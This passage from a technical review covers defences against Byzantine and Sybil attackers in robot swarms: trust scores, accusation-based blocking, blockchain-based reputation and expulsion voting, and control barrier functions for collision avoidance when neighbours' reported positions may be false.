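Methods that rely only on messages could guarantee protection against at most two malicious robots in that simulated network, while the trust-score theorem has no such limit.

This is consistent with the earlier limits. The proof that three drones cannot tolerate one Byzantine member depends on drone A receiving the same messages whether B or C is faulty. Trust scores add evidence from outside the messages. They differ on average between the two cases, so with enough scores A can tell which case it is in.

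The guarantee is also weaker in that it holds with high probability instead of with certainty. The scores have to reflect the kind of misbehavior that occurs. Radio fingerprints, for example, can expose forged names and false positions, but they would not help robot A decide whether robot B had misreported a message from robot C.

### Crowd vetting

Waiting for hundreds of observations is a problem for a moving swarm. Mallmann-Trenn and colleagues shorten the wait by letting robots pool their opinions:

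1. Each robot scores its neighbors for a few rounds and forms a provisional list of those it trusts.
2. It sends this list to its neighbors.
3. To decide about neighbor *j*, it takes a majority vote among the robots that it trusts itself and that are also in contact with *j*.

The vote works because the first step has removed most of the forged voters. Each provisional list may contain mistakes, but if the mistakes are independent, a majority of the lists is unlikely to share the same one.

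Mallmann-Trenn and colleagues tested the effect of sharing trust judgments in networks where every robot hears every other, with ten detectable attackers or forged names for each honest robot. They counted the rounds needed for at least an even chance that all the trust lists were correct. With 10, 100 and 1,000 honest robots, it took 22, 32 and 43 rounds without sharing, and 10, 7 and 6 with sharing. Larger swarms normally need more rounds because more judgments have to be right at once, but with sharing, the extra voters more than made up for that.

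Crowd vetting still assumes an honest majority, but in a milder form. Some attackers forge no names, so their signals look genuine, and they can send false trust lists. For every honest robot *i* and each of its neighbors *j*, honest robots must outnumber these hidden attackers among the robots in contact with both. Robot *i* counts toward the honest total, as does *j* if it is honest. Without this majority, *i* may be unable to tell which robots to believe. Forged names can still outnumber the real robots, and crowd vetting does not try to identify the hidden attackers.

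Mallmann-Trenn and colleagues also simulated a flock of 13 robots following a target. After ten seconds, an attacker took over three of them, and each hacked robot created one forged robot. These six used the flock's collision avoidance to push the honest robots away from the target. The honest robots identified the forged ones in time, steered around the three hacked robots and kept following the target.

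The attackers in this simulation pushed slowly. Mallmann-Trenn and colleagues also derive the shortest time in which attackers could drive a flock out of the range from which it reliably recovers. At the simulation's speeds and settings, their formula gives about 0.13 seconds. If vetting takes ten rounds, the robots would need nearly 80 rounds a second to be sure of finishing in time.

Misjudging whether a sender is real also matters more in collision avoidance than in averaging. A drone that wrongly ignores a real neighbor's altitude loses one value from an average, but if it ignores that neighbor's position while avoiding collisions, the two may collide.

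### Blocking the accuser and the accused

Robots can also judge each other by what they report. In *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues, 2023), robots accuse neighbors whose claims are physically impossible or contradict what the accuser sees. For example, if a robot reports a target where there is none, another robot close enough to see that spot can accuse it. Robots sign their accusations and forward them through the swarm.

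Byzantine robots can make false accusations, so an accusation proves only that at least one of the two robots is Byzantine. Under the protocol, each robot builds a graph of all accusations, finds a maximum matching (the largest possible set of accuser-accused pairs with no robot in more than one pair), and blocks both robots in each pair. Every pair contains at least one Byzantine robot, so F Byzantine robots can cause at most F honest ones to be blocked.

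Wardega and colleagues illustrate this with seven robots following a target. Robots 1 and 6 are Byzantine and report false sightings. Robot 0 accuses 1, robot 5 accuses 6, and robot 3, which can see the real target, accuses both. The matching pairs 0 with 1 and 3 with 6, so the swarm blocks all four. It then ignores both attackers, but also any further sightings from robot 3, the only robot that had found the target. Blocked honest robots can still move with the swarm and forward messages.

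The protocol removes every attacker under these conditions:

- Honest robots accuse only Byzantine ones.
- The membership is fixed, and a central authority has issued every identity, so Sybil attacks are impossible.
- Accusations still reach all honest robots if up to F robots refuse to forward them. In a fixed network, this takes a connectivity of F + 1, compared with the 2F + 1 that worst-case consensus requires.
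- Every group of Byzantine robots has drawn accusations from at least as many honest robots as the group has members.

The last condition implies that there must be at least as many honest robots as Byzantine ones. The first condition is demanding because it covers honest mistakes. A robot with an obstructed camera could accuse an honest neighbor of inventing a target, and the swarm might then block both honest robots. Wardega and colleagues leave such unsound accusations to future work.

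They tested the protocol in three simulated tasks:

| Task | Honest robots | Byzantine robots | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a target | 200 | 100 | False sightings |
| Synchronizing clocks | 100 | 45 | Times that are 1,000 steps ahead |
| Estimating positions | 120 | 50 | Reference positions wrong by up to 20 meters in each direction |

In all three, the honest robots eventually blocked every attacker and their errors returned to normal. W-MSR did poorly in the first two. With F = 100 in the tracking task, the robots discarded so many values that news of the target could not spread. With F = 15, some of them followed the target, but the attackers' influence never ended. (Wardega and colleagues did not test W-MSR on the third task, which does not use averaging.)

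The blocklist lets attackers do damage until enough robots have accused them. In the clock task, errors kept jumping to 1,000 steps until about step 400, or about 13 seconds if each step is one cycle of the robots' 30-hertz controllers. A clock can recover from that, but a drone that follows a false altitude into other traffic may not. If F is correct, W-MSR always keeps honest robots' values within their starting range, so it suits tasks where even a brief violation is dangerous.

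### Acting before the scores are reliable

Yemini and colleagues' robots wait before they start averaging, because plain averaging cannot undo an early mistake. Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems*, let robots start at once but keep each of them tied to its starting value:

x_i(t+1) = λ_t x_i(0) + (1 − λ_t) Σ_j w_ij(t) x_j(t)

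The sum is the usual average over the robot itself and the neighbors it currently trusts. The parameter λ_t starts high, when trust is least reliable, and shrinks toward zero as evidence accumulates. Suppose the drone at 10 meters wrongly trusts the report of 100 in the first round. Plain averaging takes it to 33.25 meters, but with λ_0 = 0.9 it moves only to

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 33.25 ≈ 12.3

meters. If it stops trusting the false drone while λ_t is still substantial, its starting value also helps to pull it back.

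The designer has to choose how fast λ_t shrinks, because a slower decline brings the robots closer to the attack-free result but takes longer to produce agreement. The waiting period is a special case in which λ_t equals 1 until the robots start averaging and 0 afterwards. Ballotta and colleagues tested their rule in simulated vehicle platoons with spoofed members. The rule still briefly let the drone in this example leave the 10-to-12-meter band, so it limits the damage from early mistakes but doesn't rule out unsafe values.

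### Attackers that misbehave only at times

The threshold of 1/2 works if false senders misbehave consistently. Suppose a robot's transmissions average 0.4 when it attacks and 0.6 when it doesn't. If it attacks in a fraction *p* of rounds, its overall average is

0.6 − 0.2p

An attacker active in 30 percent of rounds averages 0.54. Its total keeps rising, and the other robots become more and more certain that it is honest.

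Akgün, Aydın and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks*, replace the fixed threshold with a comparison between neighbors. Each robot finds the neighbor with the highest total score and distrusts any other whose score trails it by more than an allowed gap, which changes over time. In the example, the intermittent attacker falls behind an honest neighbor by 0.06 points per round on average, or 60 points after 1,000 rounds. The scores of two honest neighbors also drift apart by chance, but typically only in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. An allowed gap that grows faster than this random drift but more slowly than the attacker's deficit will eventually separate the attacker from the honest neighbors.

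Akgün and colleagues prove that mistakes stop after a finite but random time, even if attackers decide when to strike based on their own past attacks. That time depends partly on a lower bound on how often they attack, so an attacker that rarely strikes is harder to catch.

Such an attacker can earn trust before it attacks. Under the fixed threshold, 500 rounds of good behavior at 0.6 build up a surplus of 50 points. If the robot then attacks in every round, it loses 0.1 points each time and remains trusted for about 500 more rounds. The constant report of 100 meters brought the averaging drones within a meter of that value in only 16 rounds. A longer waiting period doesn't help, because the attacker can use the extra time to build a larger surplus.

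Comparing neighbors' scores with one another removes most of that advantage. Honest neighbors earn the same surplus, so the attacker starts to fall behind as soon as it attacks, though it may still have time for one decisive attack before the gap becomes too large. Forged names are less suited to this strategy if the scores come from radio fingerprints, because the names share a transmitter even when their messages are true.

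### When the scores are not independent

All these error bounds assume that the scores are independent. Yemini and colleagues acknowledge that this may fail if the robots and everything around them stay perfectly still, though they consider this uncommon. It seems more likely for robots parked at a work site or drones hovering in formation. If conditions change so slowly that each score is effectively repeated ten times, 500 scores contain only 50 independent ones. With *d* = 0.1, the bound on misclassification is then e^(−1), or about 37 percent, instead of 0.005 percent. Moving between observations would help make the scores independent.

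Crowd vetting also requires independence between robots. Neighbors that are close together may receive the same misleading reflection, and a vote among them would then count one error several times. Akgün and colleagues relax this assumption for attackers, whose scores may depend on earlier attacks, but still require honest neighbors' scores to be independent over time.

### Real robots with false readings

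A robot can have its own transmitter, report its true position and still send a wrong measurement, for example because its sensor is dirty. Its radio fingerprint would be genuine, and so would its signature. More observations would only make its neighbors more confident in the robot.

Positions are a partial exception, because the direction of a signal is evidence about where the sender is. Suppose a drone 50 meters away flies level with the receiver but claims to be 89 meters higher. Its signal would arrive horizontally, but a signal from the claimed position would arrive from about 60 degrees above the horizontal. Gil and colleagues' method can measure such angles to within a few degrees, so it could detect the false altitude whether it came from a broken altimeter or a deliberate lie. But it would miss a counterfeit satellite signal that shifts all the drones' reported positions equally,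 because the directions between the drones would still match their reports.

For other measurements, a swarm needs to combine radio checks with a rule that limits the influence of false values. In Mallmann-Trenn and colleagues' simulation, 12 real robots vetted their neighbors, ignored the two forged robots, and then used W-MSR to agree on the target's position. F then refers to a number of physical robots again, which a designer may be able to estimate. The network of real robots still has to be robust enough for that F, and in this example it could not have tolerated even one real robot with a false reading.

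## Shared ledgers and reputation in robot swarms

A robot with a genuine radio signal but a dirty sensor can keep sending false readings. W-MSR drops the extreme values in each round but keeps no record of which robots sent them. A shared history of reports would let the swarm give less weight to robots that repeatedly send bad readings. Without a central computer, the robots have to keep that history themselves, and some may try to rewrite it.

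A blockchain makes it hard for a robot to rewrite old messages. Every robot stores a copy of the same chain of blocks. Each block contains a batch of signed messages and a short code computed from the previous block. If a robot alters an old message, the codes no longer match, and its neighbors reject the altered copy. A smart contract is a program on the blockchain. Every robot runs it on the same messages in the same order, so they all get the same result.

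Bitcoin decides who adds the next block through heavy computation, which would drain a small robot's battery. Robot swarms mostly use proof of authority instead, in which robots on an approved list take turns adding blocks. With N robots on the list, each may add at most one of any ⌊N/2⌋ + 1 consecutive blocks, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. In a swarm of 24, each robot may add at most one of any 13 consecutive blocks, so the chain keeps growing only if at least 13 robots take part.

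As with signatures, none of this shows whether a message was true. Pacheco and colleagues call this the oracle problem, because an outside source that supplies a blockchain with facts is called an oracle. The contract needs other evidence, usually reports from other robots.

### A deposit on every estimate

In 2023, Strobel and colleagues gave robots a currency that they could earn only by sending plausible readings. Up to 24 Pi-pucks, small wheeled robots with a cheap onboard computer, drove at random over a floor of black and white tiles, 25 percent of them white. Each robot checked the color beneath it once a second and calculated the share of white readings so far. Robots could exchange data only within about 10 centimeters of each other. The contract worked as follows:

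1. A robot deposits 40 tokens with each estimate it submits.
2. Once the contract has as many estimates as there are robots, it rejects those that are too far from the swarm's current estimate. In the first round there is no current estimate, so it accepts them all.
3. The average of the accepted estimates becomes the new swarm estimate.
4. Robots with accepted estimates get their deposits back, plus an equal share of the deposits that the others lost.

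For example, if the contract accepts 13 of 16 robots' estimates, the other three robots lose 120 tokens in total, and each of the 13 gains about 9.2.

Every robot also receives 20 tokens at blocks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, to let all of them take part at the start. Blocks are at least 15 seconds apart, so ten hours contain at most 2,400 blocks and 12 payments. These add up to 240 tokens, enough for only six rejected estimates.

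Strobel and colleagues made zero, three, six or nine of the 24 robots Byzantine by having them always report 0 percent white. With nine Byzantine robots, the swarm's median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points, compared with 0.6 when every robot was honest. A plain average of all the robots' estimates had an error of 0.5 points without Byzantine robots, and this error grew roughly in proportion to their number. If nine robots report zero and the other 15 correctly report 25 percent, the plain average is 15.6 percent, an error of 9.4 points.

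This protection slowed the swarm when there were more Byzantine robots, because the contract rejected more estimates and the swarm needed longer to collect enough good ones. In simulations with up to 120 robots, a quarter of them Byzantine, the median error stayed below 3 points. Going from eight robots to 120, in an arena that grew in proportion, less than doubled the time to reach a result.

These results depend heavily on the rejection threshold. Strobel and colleagues give it as 20 percentage points. Zakir and colleagues, who include all three of the earlier authors, give 10 points for the same method, which fits the results better. If each robot contributes one estimate to the first round and nine robots report zero, the first swarm estimate is 15.6 percent. With a threshold of 20 points, the swarm would keep accepting the zeros and its estimate would stay there. With a threshold of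 10, it would reject the zeros and only just accept the correct value of 25 percent.

A tenth Byzantine robot would lower the first estimate to 14.6 percent, and the contract would then reject accurate readings. On a half-white floor, five Byzantine robots would be enough to cause this. All the experiments used floors that were 25 percent white, so the tolerance of nine Byzantine robots out of 24 may not carry over to other floors, let alone other tasks.

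### Voting on who stays

The token economy assumed a fixed membership. Zakir and colleagues tested its filter in an open swarm, which robots can join during the mission. When a new robot that always reported zero joined a healthy swarm of eight every two minutes, the estimate stayed correct. But when half the original robots were Byzantine, the filter failed, and adding honest robots did not help. This follows from the same arithmetic, since the first estimate is 12.5 percent and an accurate reading of 25 percent is already more than 10 points away.

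A more careful attacker can read the threshold in the contract, which is public, and stay just inside it. Zakir and colleagues had such robots report 9 points below the current swarm estimate. If they send a fraction *p* of the estimates and the honest robots all report 25, the swarm settles at

25 − 9p/(1 − p)

percent. With a third of the estimates false, that is 20.5 percent. If slightly more than half are false, the gap exceeds 10 points and the contract starts rejecting the honest robots. The estimate then drops by 9 points a round until it reaches zero.

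Zakir and colleagues therefore let the robots vote on expulsions. They call the result a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a group whose members vote and that uses a smart contract to carry out its rules. About every eight minutes, each robot examines the others' recent estimates. It first looks for collusion, meaning three or more nearly identical estimates. If it finds none, it looks for estimates unusually far from the average, given how much they currently vary. A vote starts once at least half the robots, and at least five, have asked for one. Each voter submits a list of suspects, and the contract expels any robot named on at least half the lists and at least five.

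The contract counts the votes but does not contain the detection method, so robots can keep their methods private and attackers have no published threshold to aim for. New robots can vote only after submitting a set number of valid estimates.

The simulations compared probation periods of one and ten estimates. Each simulation lasted an hour and started with 12 robots on a floor where the white tiles were clustered in two corners. Crude attackers always reported zero, while subtle ones reported values 9 points below the swarm estimate. Both types voted to expel the honest robots closest to the average.

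| Starting swarm | Newcomers | One-estimate probation | Ten-estimate probation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 honest, 4 Byzantine | Three per expulsion, half of them Byzantine on average | More honest robots expelled | Similar detection of crude attackers, much better detection of subtle ones |
| 12 honest | All Byzantine: some at 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 minutes, and two per expulsion | Byzantine share reaches 100%; error stays high | Byzantine share reaches up to 80%, then falls below 33% |
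| 12 honest | Same timing, half of them Byzantine on average | More subtle attackers remain | Subtle attackers almost disappear, but the swarm also expels many honest robots |

In all three tests, the longer probation gave a similar or higher true positive rate (the share of Byzantine robots expelled) and a lower false positive rate (the share of honest robots expelled). The difference was clearest in the second test, where the short probation let attackers begin voting almost at once and expel the original honest robots. Zakir and colleagues also saw block production stall. Only the 12 original honest robots could add blocks, and each could add at most one in seven. If the approved list still counted the expelled robots, six expulsions would have been enough to stop the chain and all further votes.

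The second test also makes the detection method look somewhat better than it is, because all the newcomers were attackers sending similar values, which is what the collusion check looks for. Attackers who spread out their estimates would be harder to catch. An attacker that behaves well during probation can still vote afterward, so probation only delays it. Zakir and colleagues suggest judging robots on their whole history, but the method they tested uses only recent rounds. They ran each setting ten times in simulation. They also repeated the second test on real robots, once per setting, and swarm sizes fell in a similar way.

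### Expelling honest robots

Even with the longer probation, the swarm expelled honest robots, partly because the tiles were clustered. A robot that spends its first minutes in a white corner reports a high share of white. Zakir and colleagues found that final estimates varied widely in a run with 12 honest robots on a clustered floor. In the token economy, where the floor was evenly mixed, two honest robots also submitted inaccurate estimates early on, lost their deposits, and earned far fewer tokens than the others over the next ten hours.

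The collusion check can expel honest robots for agreeing too closely, so they risk expulsion whether they agree or disagree with the others. Their estimates naturally become more alike as they see more of the floor. In the tests, each expulsion let in two or three new robots, so a mistaken expulsion could replace an honest robot with several attackers.

This is especially serious for swarms that look for rare events. If one robot in a harbor has found an oil leak and 23 others are in clean water, its correct reading is the outlier. A designer can reduce the problem by having robots compare only readings taken in the same place, or by sending other robots to check the reading before any robot votes.

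Swarm Oracle, Pacheco and colleagues' system for robots with different owners, reduces the influence of robots that report badly instead of expelling them, because fault detection produces false positives. Both recovered robots and attackers can regain influence.

### Reputation as voting weight

In the Swarm Oracle experiments, 12 robots with cameras must agree on the color of a valuable landmark. They start with equal numbers of reputation tokens. Each report contains the color a robot saw, its vote on whether the landmark is valuable, and a deposit of a fixed share of its tokens. The contract groups reports of similar colors. Once the deposits in a group reach two-thirds of what all the robots together could deposit, the vote backed by more tokens wins, and the robots that cast it share the losers' deposits.

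At the start, two-thirds means eight robots, so four attackers have at most half the votes, which isn't enough to win. If the contract waited for nine, the four could block every decision by staying silent. If it waited for only six, they could be a majority of those reporting.

This leaves no margin for accidents. If four attackers vote for the wrong landmark and one honest robot misreads the color, that landmark wins five to three. If the attackers stay silent, all eight honest robots must report, and a single robot with a stuck wheel can hold up the decision.

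In 160 trials on real robots with one to four attackers, Swarm Oracle never accepted a false landmark. One or two attackers increased the time to agreement by less than half, but three or four increased it sharply. Pacheco and colleagues also ran 400 longer simulations with four attackers. In five of them, the attackers took over, ending with more than 60 percent of the tokens. In the other 395, the attackers lost influence, and the average time to agreement fell from 6 minutes to 3.7 after about five decisions.

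When a swarm weights votes by past success, whichever side wins the first votes gains weight in later ones. This helps the swarm recover from a minority of attackers, but it can also entrench an early mistake.

Silent robots need a separate penalty because they deposit nothing. After each decision, the contract creates new tokens for the robots that voted with the majority, which shrinks everyone else's share. When Pacheco and colleagues turned off this token creation, silent attackers kept their influence. Attackers that physically interfered, by lining up in front of the landmark and blocking the others' view, lost reputation more slowly than attackers that sent false reports, although both groups caused similar delays.

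### Checking reports against geometry

Some tasks allow a stronger check than comparison with the majority. *Byzantine Fault Detection in Swarm-SLAM Using Blockchain and Geometric Constraints* (Moroncelli, Pacheco and colleagues, 2024) studies robots that build a shared map. When two robots recognize the same scene, one calculates its displacement from the other. The robots use this link to join their maps, so a false link distorts the combined map.

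The contract accepts a link only as part of a triangle of links from three different robots. The displacements from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A should add up to zero, within a small allowance for noise. If they don't, the contract can't identify which robot is at fault, so it returns none of their deposits.

In simulations with eight robots, the Byzantine robots added 10 meters to both coordinates of every link. A single Byzantine robot caused large errors in the map without the check. With the check, the error stayed close to zero even when five robots were Byzantine, because the three honest robots could still form a triangle.

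This doesn't mean that the system can survive any Byzantine majority, because the five robots falsified only their map data and otherwise ran the blockchain correctly. Their errors also all pointed in the same direction, so they could not cancel. Two colluding robots could add 10 meters to one link of a triangle and subtract 10 meters from another, and the triangle would still close. The contract can require each link to pass checks in several triangles with different robots, but Moroncelli and colleagues did not test the system against collusion.

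Extra checks would also slow an already slow system. Even with no Byzantine robots, fewer than half the links had passed the check and entered the map after 40 minutes.

### When the swarm splits

All these contracts assume that the robots have the same record. If a swarm splits into groups that are out of contact, each group can add its own blocks, and the copies diverge. When the groups meet again, the robots keep the chain with the higher score, which is usually the longer one, and discard the other group's blocks.

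That can be too late if robots have already acted on the discarded blocks. In *Analysis and Mitigation of Inconsistencies in Blockchain-Enabled Robot Swarms*, Simionato, Strobel and colleagues give the example of rescue robots that vote on whom to save first. If one copy of the record lists person A first and another lists person B, the robots may split up, leaving too few in either place to carry anyone out.

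Robots can reduce this risk by waiting until several more blocks, called confirmations, have followed the one they want to act on. The limit on how often each robot may add a block helps here. In a swarm of 16, a cut-off group of five can add at most five blocks before it has to stop. But waiting takes time. Simionato and colleagues simulated robots with a radio range of 10 centimeters and measured how often a robot's record was consistent with the longest chain, apart from blocks too recent to count as final:

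| Robots | Confirmations | Chance of acting on consistent information | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | about 80% | 100 seconds |
| 24 | 6 | about 80% | 120 seconds |
| 16 | 4 | about 74% | 97 seconds |
| 16, with longer range when needed | 4 | about 84% | 81 seconds |
| 16, with longer range when needed | 10 | 97% | about 200 seconds |

The proposed remedy is a longer radio range. If a robot's latest block is more than 45 seconds old, which indicates a possible split, the robot extends its range to 50 centimeters until it has caught up. The robots spent only 7.3 percent of their time in this mode, so it used little extra energy.

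Extending a robot's communication range works if distance caused the split, but it would help less against a jammer or a thick wall. Strobel and colleagues had also kept the range at 10 centimeters partly to shut out attackers further away, so extending it gives up some of that protection.

A ledger can also let branches grow separately and merge them later. This preserves every group's data, but Simionato and colleagues object that it can leave contradictions unresolved and that no block ever becomes final for the whole swarm. The rescue robots would have both votes in the merged record but still no decision about where to go.

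### Is a ledger worth the trouble?

Storage and computing are the weakest objections to running a blockchain on swarm robots. In a ten-hour simulation with 120 robots, the blockchain grew to 73.6 megabytes, so a Pi-puck's 16-gigabyte card would last for weeks. On real Pi-pucks, the blockchain software used about a quarter of the processor's capacity. Each simulated robot sent about 2 kilobytes a second on average.

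Delay is a much bigger problem. A drone flying at 10 meters per second covers almost a kilometer in the 97 seconds it takes to get four confirmations. At ten rounds a second, the averaging drones came within a meter of the false altitude in less than two seconds, so a ledger would have been too slow to prevent the accident and would only have recorded it.

The ledger also needs an honest majority among the robots that maintain it, whatever the contract does. According to Pacheco and colleagues, proof of authority tolerates just under half the robots being Byzantine only if the robots' clocks are synchronized, and otherwise the limit is a third. Errors in the contract are another risk. Zakir and colleagues mention the 2016 attack that exploited a flaw in the code of The DAO, an investment fund.

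In return, the swarm gets a record that no robot can deny or secretly change. Strobel and colleagues point out that investigators can recover the whole history from any one robot, even if the others are lost or destroyed. The ledger also lets the swarm act on a robot's past behavior, so that attackers lose influence permanently instead of using up the allowance F in every round.

It is less clear whether this requires a blockchain. Strobel and colleagues argue that leaving out any of a blockchain's main components would make the system insecure. Pacheco and colleagues call a blockchain "not strictly necessary", since the robots mainly need to agree on the order of reports and prevent anyone from spending the same token twice. If membership is fixed, robots can also use signed accusations to remove repeat offenders without a ledger. A blockchain therefore seems most useful when the robots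 belong to several owners who don't trust one another, or when robots join and leave the swarm. For a fixed swarm with a single owner, ordinary signed logs would probably provide most of the audit trail with less overhead.

The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers, with Strobel and Dorigo co-authoring all five studies. Nearly all the experiments used slow ground robots in small indoor arenas, where waiting a minute for a block does no harm. For faster tasks, Strobel and colleagues suggest that the contract could handle safety-critical data while each robot processes time-critical data locally, but the data used for collision avoidance are both.

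## Avoiding collisions when reported positions may be false

W-MSR can bring honest drones to the same altitude within a safe band, but it does nothing to keep them apart. It even makes collisions more likely, because drones that have all settled at 11.5 meters can no longer fly over each other as they could at 10 and 12 meters. If robots reached perfect consensus on their positions, they would all be in the same spot. Keeping them apart takes a separate rule for each pair of robots, and that rule depends on their positions, which robots often get only from each other's messages.

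### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a function of the robots' state that is at least zero when the state is safe and negative when it isn't. For two robots at positions p_i and p_j that must stay at least *d* apart, *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (2026) uses

h = |p_i − p_j|² − d²

Checking that *h* is positive isn't enough, since the robots may be approaching too fast to stop. The method therefore limits how quickly *h* may fall:

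dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. Robots that are far apart may approach quickly, and robots at the minimum distance may not get any closer. If *h* starts above zero and the condition always holds, *h* is never less than h(0) × e^(−γt), so it never reaches zero.

Suppose two drones are 4 meters apart, the minimum allowed distance is 2 meters, and γ is 1 per second. Then *h* is 16 − 4 = 12. If the distance *D* shrinks at speed *c*, *h* falls at a rate of 2*Dc*, or 8*c*. This rate may not exceed γ*h*, which is 12, so the drones may approach each other at no more than 1.5 meters per second. At 3 meters apart the limit is 0.83 meters per second, and at 2 meters it is zero.

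A safety filter applies this condition to whatever command the robot's planner produces. In every control cycle it solves

minimize |u − u_plan|² subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh for every neighbor

where u_plan is the planned command and *u* is the one the robot carries out. If a drone plans to fly at 3 meters per second toward a neighbor hovering 4 meters away, and at 4 meters per second sideways, the filter cuts the 3 to 1.5 and leaves the sideways speed alone. If the plan already satisfies the condition, the filter changes nothing.

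The filter works the same way however the plan was made, so it also protects against plans based on false messages. With h = 12 minus the altitude in meters, a filter using a working altimeter would have kept the averaging drones below 12 meters, whatever the fourth drone reported.

Real drones cannot change speed instantly, so the filter has to act early enough for them to brake. *Collision-Aware Density-Driven Control of Multi-Agent Systems via Control Barrier Functions* (2025) adds a second barrier function that lowers the permitted speed toward an obstacle as the robot gets closer.

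### A margin for old and inexact messages

When a drone computes *h* from reported positions, the true gap may be smaller than the reported one. Suppose the minimum gap is 2 meters, the reported gap can be off by 0.5 meters, messages can be 0.2 seconds old, and the drones can approach each other at up to 10 meters per second. The reported gap must then be at least

2 + 0.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.5 meters

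If both drones' positions can be off by 0.5 meters, the gap can be off by 1 meter, and the requirement rises to 5 meters.

Braking distance adds to this margin. A drone that flies at 10 meters per second toward a hovering neighbor and slows by 5 meters per second every second needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 meters to stop. With the original 0.5-meter error, it must start braking at a reported gap of 14.5 meters. At 2 meters per second, the same calculation gives 3.3 meters, so flying slowly is the easiest way to reduce the margin.

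Cavorsi, Capelli and colleagues (2022) use a similar correction in *Multi-Robot Adversarial Resilience using Control Barrier Functions*. They subtract 2u_max(κ + τ) from the distance between two robots, where u_max is a robot's top speed, τ is the communication delay and κ is an allowance for robots' imperfect execution of commands. For drones with a top speed of 5 meters per second and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the delay alone subtracts the same 2 meters as above. In their experiments with wheeled robots, they set κ to 0.5, which would increase the deduction for these drones to 7 meters.

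### When the error has no limit

The margin works only because the position error has a known bound. If a neighbor can report any position, no finite margin is large enough. For example, if a designer requires a reported gap of 100 meters, a drone one meter away could report that it is 101 meters away. The honest drone would compute a positive *h* and could fly into the other drone while its filter showed no violation.

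The honest drone needs the position from another source, such as its own camera or a trusted tracking station on the ground. If it has only its own sensors, a cautious fallback is to fly slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see. Suppose its camera sees 6 meters ahead, with an error of 0.1 meters and a delay of 0.05 seconds. It can then approach a stationary object at up to 6 meters per second, because

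2 + 0.1 + 0.05 × 6 + 6²/(2 × 5) = 6 meters

If the object may also be moving toward it, the drone has to fly more slowly still.

Another approach is to detect large falsifications and rely on the safety margin to cover small ones. *Secure Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles Using Trust-Aware Robust Event-Triggered Control Barrier Functions* (2024) considers cars that exchange their states with a roadside unit. An attacker can add a bias to this data, but must keep it within a fixed limit to stay undetected. The paper also assumes a limit on the number of fake vehicles, because an attacker has limited resources and energy.

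Radio-based trust scores could help a swarm detect large errors in reported positions, but checking only a signal's direction would miss a false distance. A drone 5 meters to the north that reports being 50 meters to the north still sends its signal from the direction it reported. Collision avoidance depends mainly on distance, so the swarm would need to measure that too.

### Three kinds of dangerous neighbor

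Lying about position is only one way for a neighbor to cause a collision:

| Threat | Effect on collision avoidance | What the honest robot needs |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbor lies about its position | The honest robot computes the wrong *h* | An independent measurement, or a limit on the size of the lie |
| The neighbor moves adversarially, for example by chasing | The true *h* falls as fast as the neighbor can make it fall | The neighbor's true position and top speed, and enough speed of its own to get away |
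| The neighbor refuses to share the work of avoidance | The honest robot has to do all of it | The neighbor's true position, and room to maneuver |

One robot can do all three at once. Most research on barrier functions and adversaries addresses movement and assumes that reported positions are true.

The work by Cavorsi and colleagues covers none of these threats, despite the words "adversarial resilience" in its title. Their adversary lies about its preferred heading. The robots run W-MSR to agree on a heading, and a barrier function keeps their network connected enough for this to work:

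h = λ₂ − 4F − ε

Here λ₂ is the network's algebraic connectivity and ε is a small positive number. The filter also enforces minimum distances to other robots and obstacles.

In 20 experiments with wheeled robots on a 4-by-8-meter floor, one adversary kept reporting a heading of 90 degrees while moving along with the group. The other robots agreed on a heading, kept λ₂ above the threshold and avoided collisions. In a comparison run with a filter that only kept the network connected, two robots strayed too far from the group and never agreed on its heading.

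A motion-capture system supplied all the positions in these experiments. If the robots had reported their own positions, a false report could have corrupted both the collision check and the calculation of λ₂, since the robots infer the strength of their links from distances. *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) similarly criticizes earlier controllers of this kind because they often need the state of the whole network, which is hard to obtain when some robots share inaccurate information.

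### Neighbors that chase

An honest robot can allow for the worst movement a neighbor is capable of. Suppose an adversary with a top speed of 2 meters per second heads straight for an honest drone, again with a minimum gap of 2 meters and γ = 1. If the honest drone retreats at speed *r*, the gap D shrinks at 2 − r, and the barrier condition becomes

2D(2 − r) ≤ D² − 4

The honest drone must retreat at a speed of at least 0.5 meters per second when the gap is 4 meters, about 1.2 meters per second at 3 meters, and the adversary's full speed of 2 meters per second at 2 meters. A drone with a top speed of 1.5 meters per second cannot satisfy the condition once the gap falls below about 2.6 meters.

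Usevitch and Panagou (2021), in *Adversarial Resilience for Sampled-Data Systems under High-Relative-Degree Safety Constraints*, extend this idea to groups of robots that measure and act only at intervals. In each cycle, every honest robot does the following:

1. It calculates how much harm each adversary could do to the barrier function within its physical limits.
2. It adds the effect of the latest commands that the other honest robots have broadcast.
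3. It adds a margin for disturbances and for whatever may change before its next measurement.
4. It picks the command closest to its plan that still satisfies the condition. If there is none, it uses the command that does the most to restore safety.

Usevitch and Panagou prove that the group stays safe, however the adversaries move within their limits, as long as a command satisfying the condition exists in every cycle. In one simulation, two of five robots chased their nearest honest neighbors while the honest ones followed a moving formation. The honest robots stayed safe, although some needed the best-effort command at times. In a repeat of the run without the margin in step 3, the honest robots violated the safety limit, even though they updated their commands about 100 times a second. In another simulation, four honest robots stayed safe among four adversaries and ten spherical obstacles.

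The adversaries' top speed was half that of the honest robots in the first simulation and three quarters in the second. The honest robots also had correct information about every robot's position and which robots were adversarial, a limitation that Prorok and colleagues point out in their survey. A swarm would therefore need another way to identify its attackers before it could use this method.

Usevitch (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, replaces the single number *h* with a symmetric matrix and treats a state as safe when none of the matrix's eigenvalues is negative. This suits requirements on a whole network, because algebraic connectivity is an eigenvalue. The required safety margin is proportional to the time between measurements. The paper again covers adversarial movement but not false positions. Its results are purely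 theoretical and assume that a safe command exists for every state the robots might reach.

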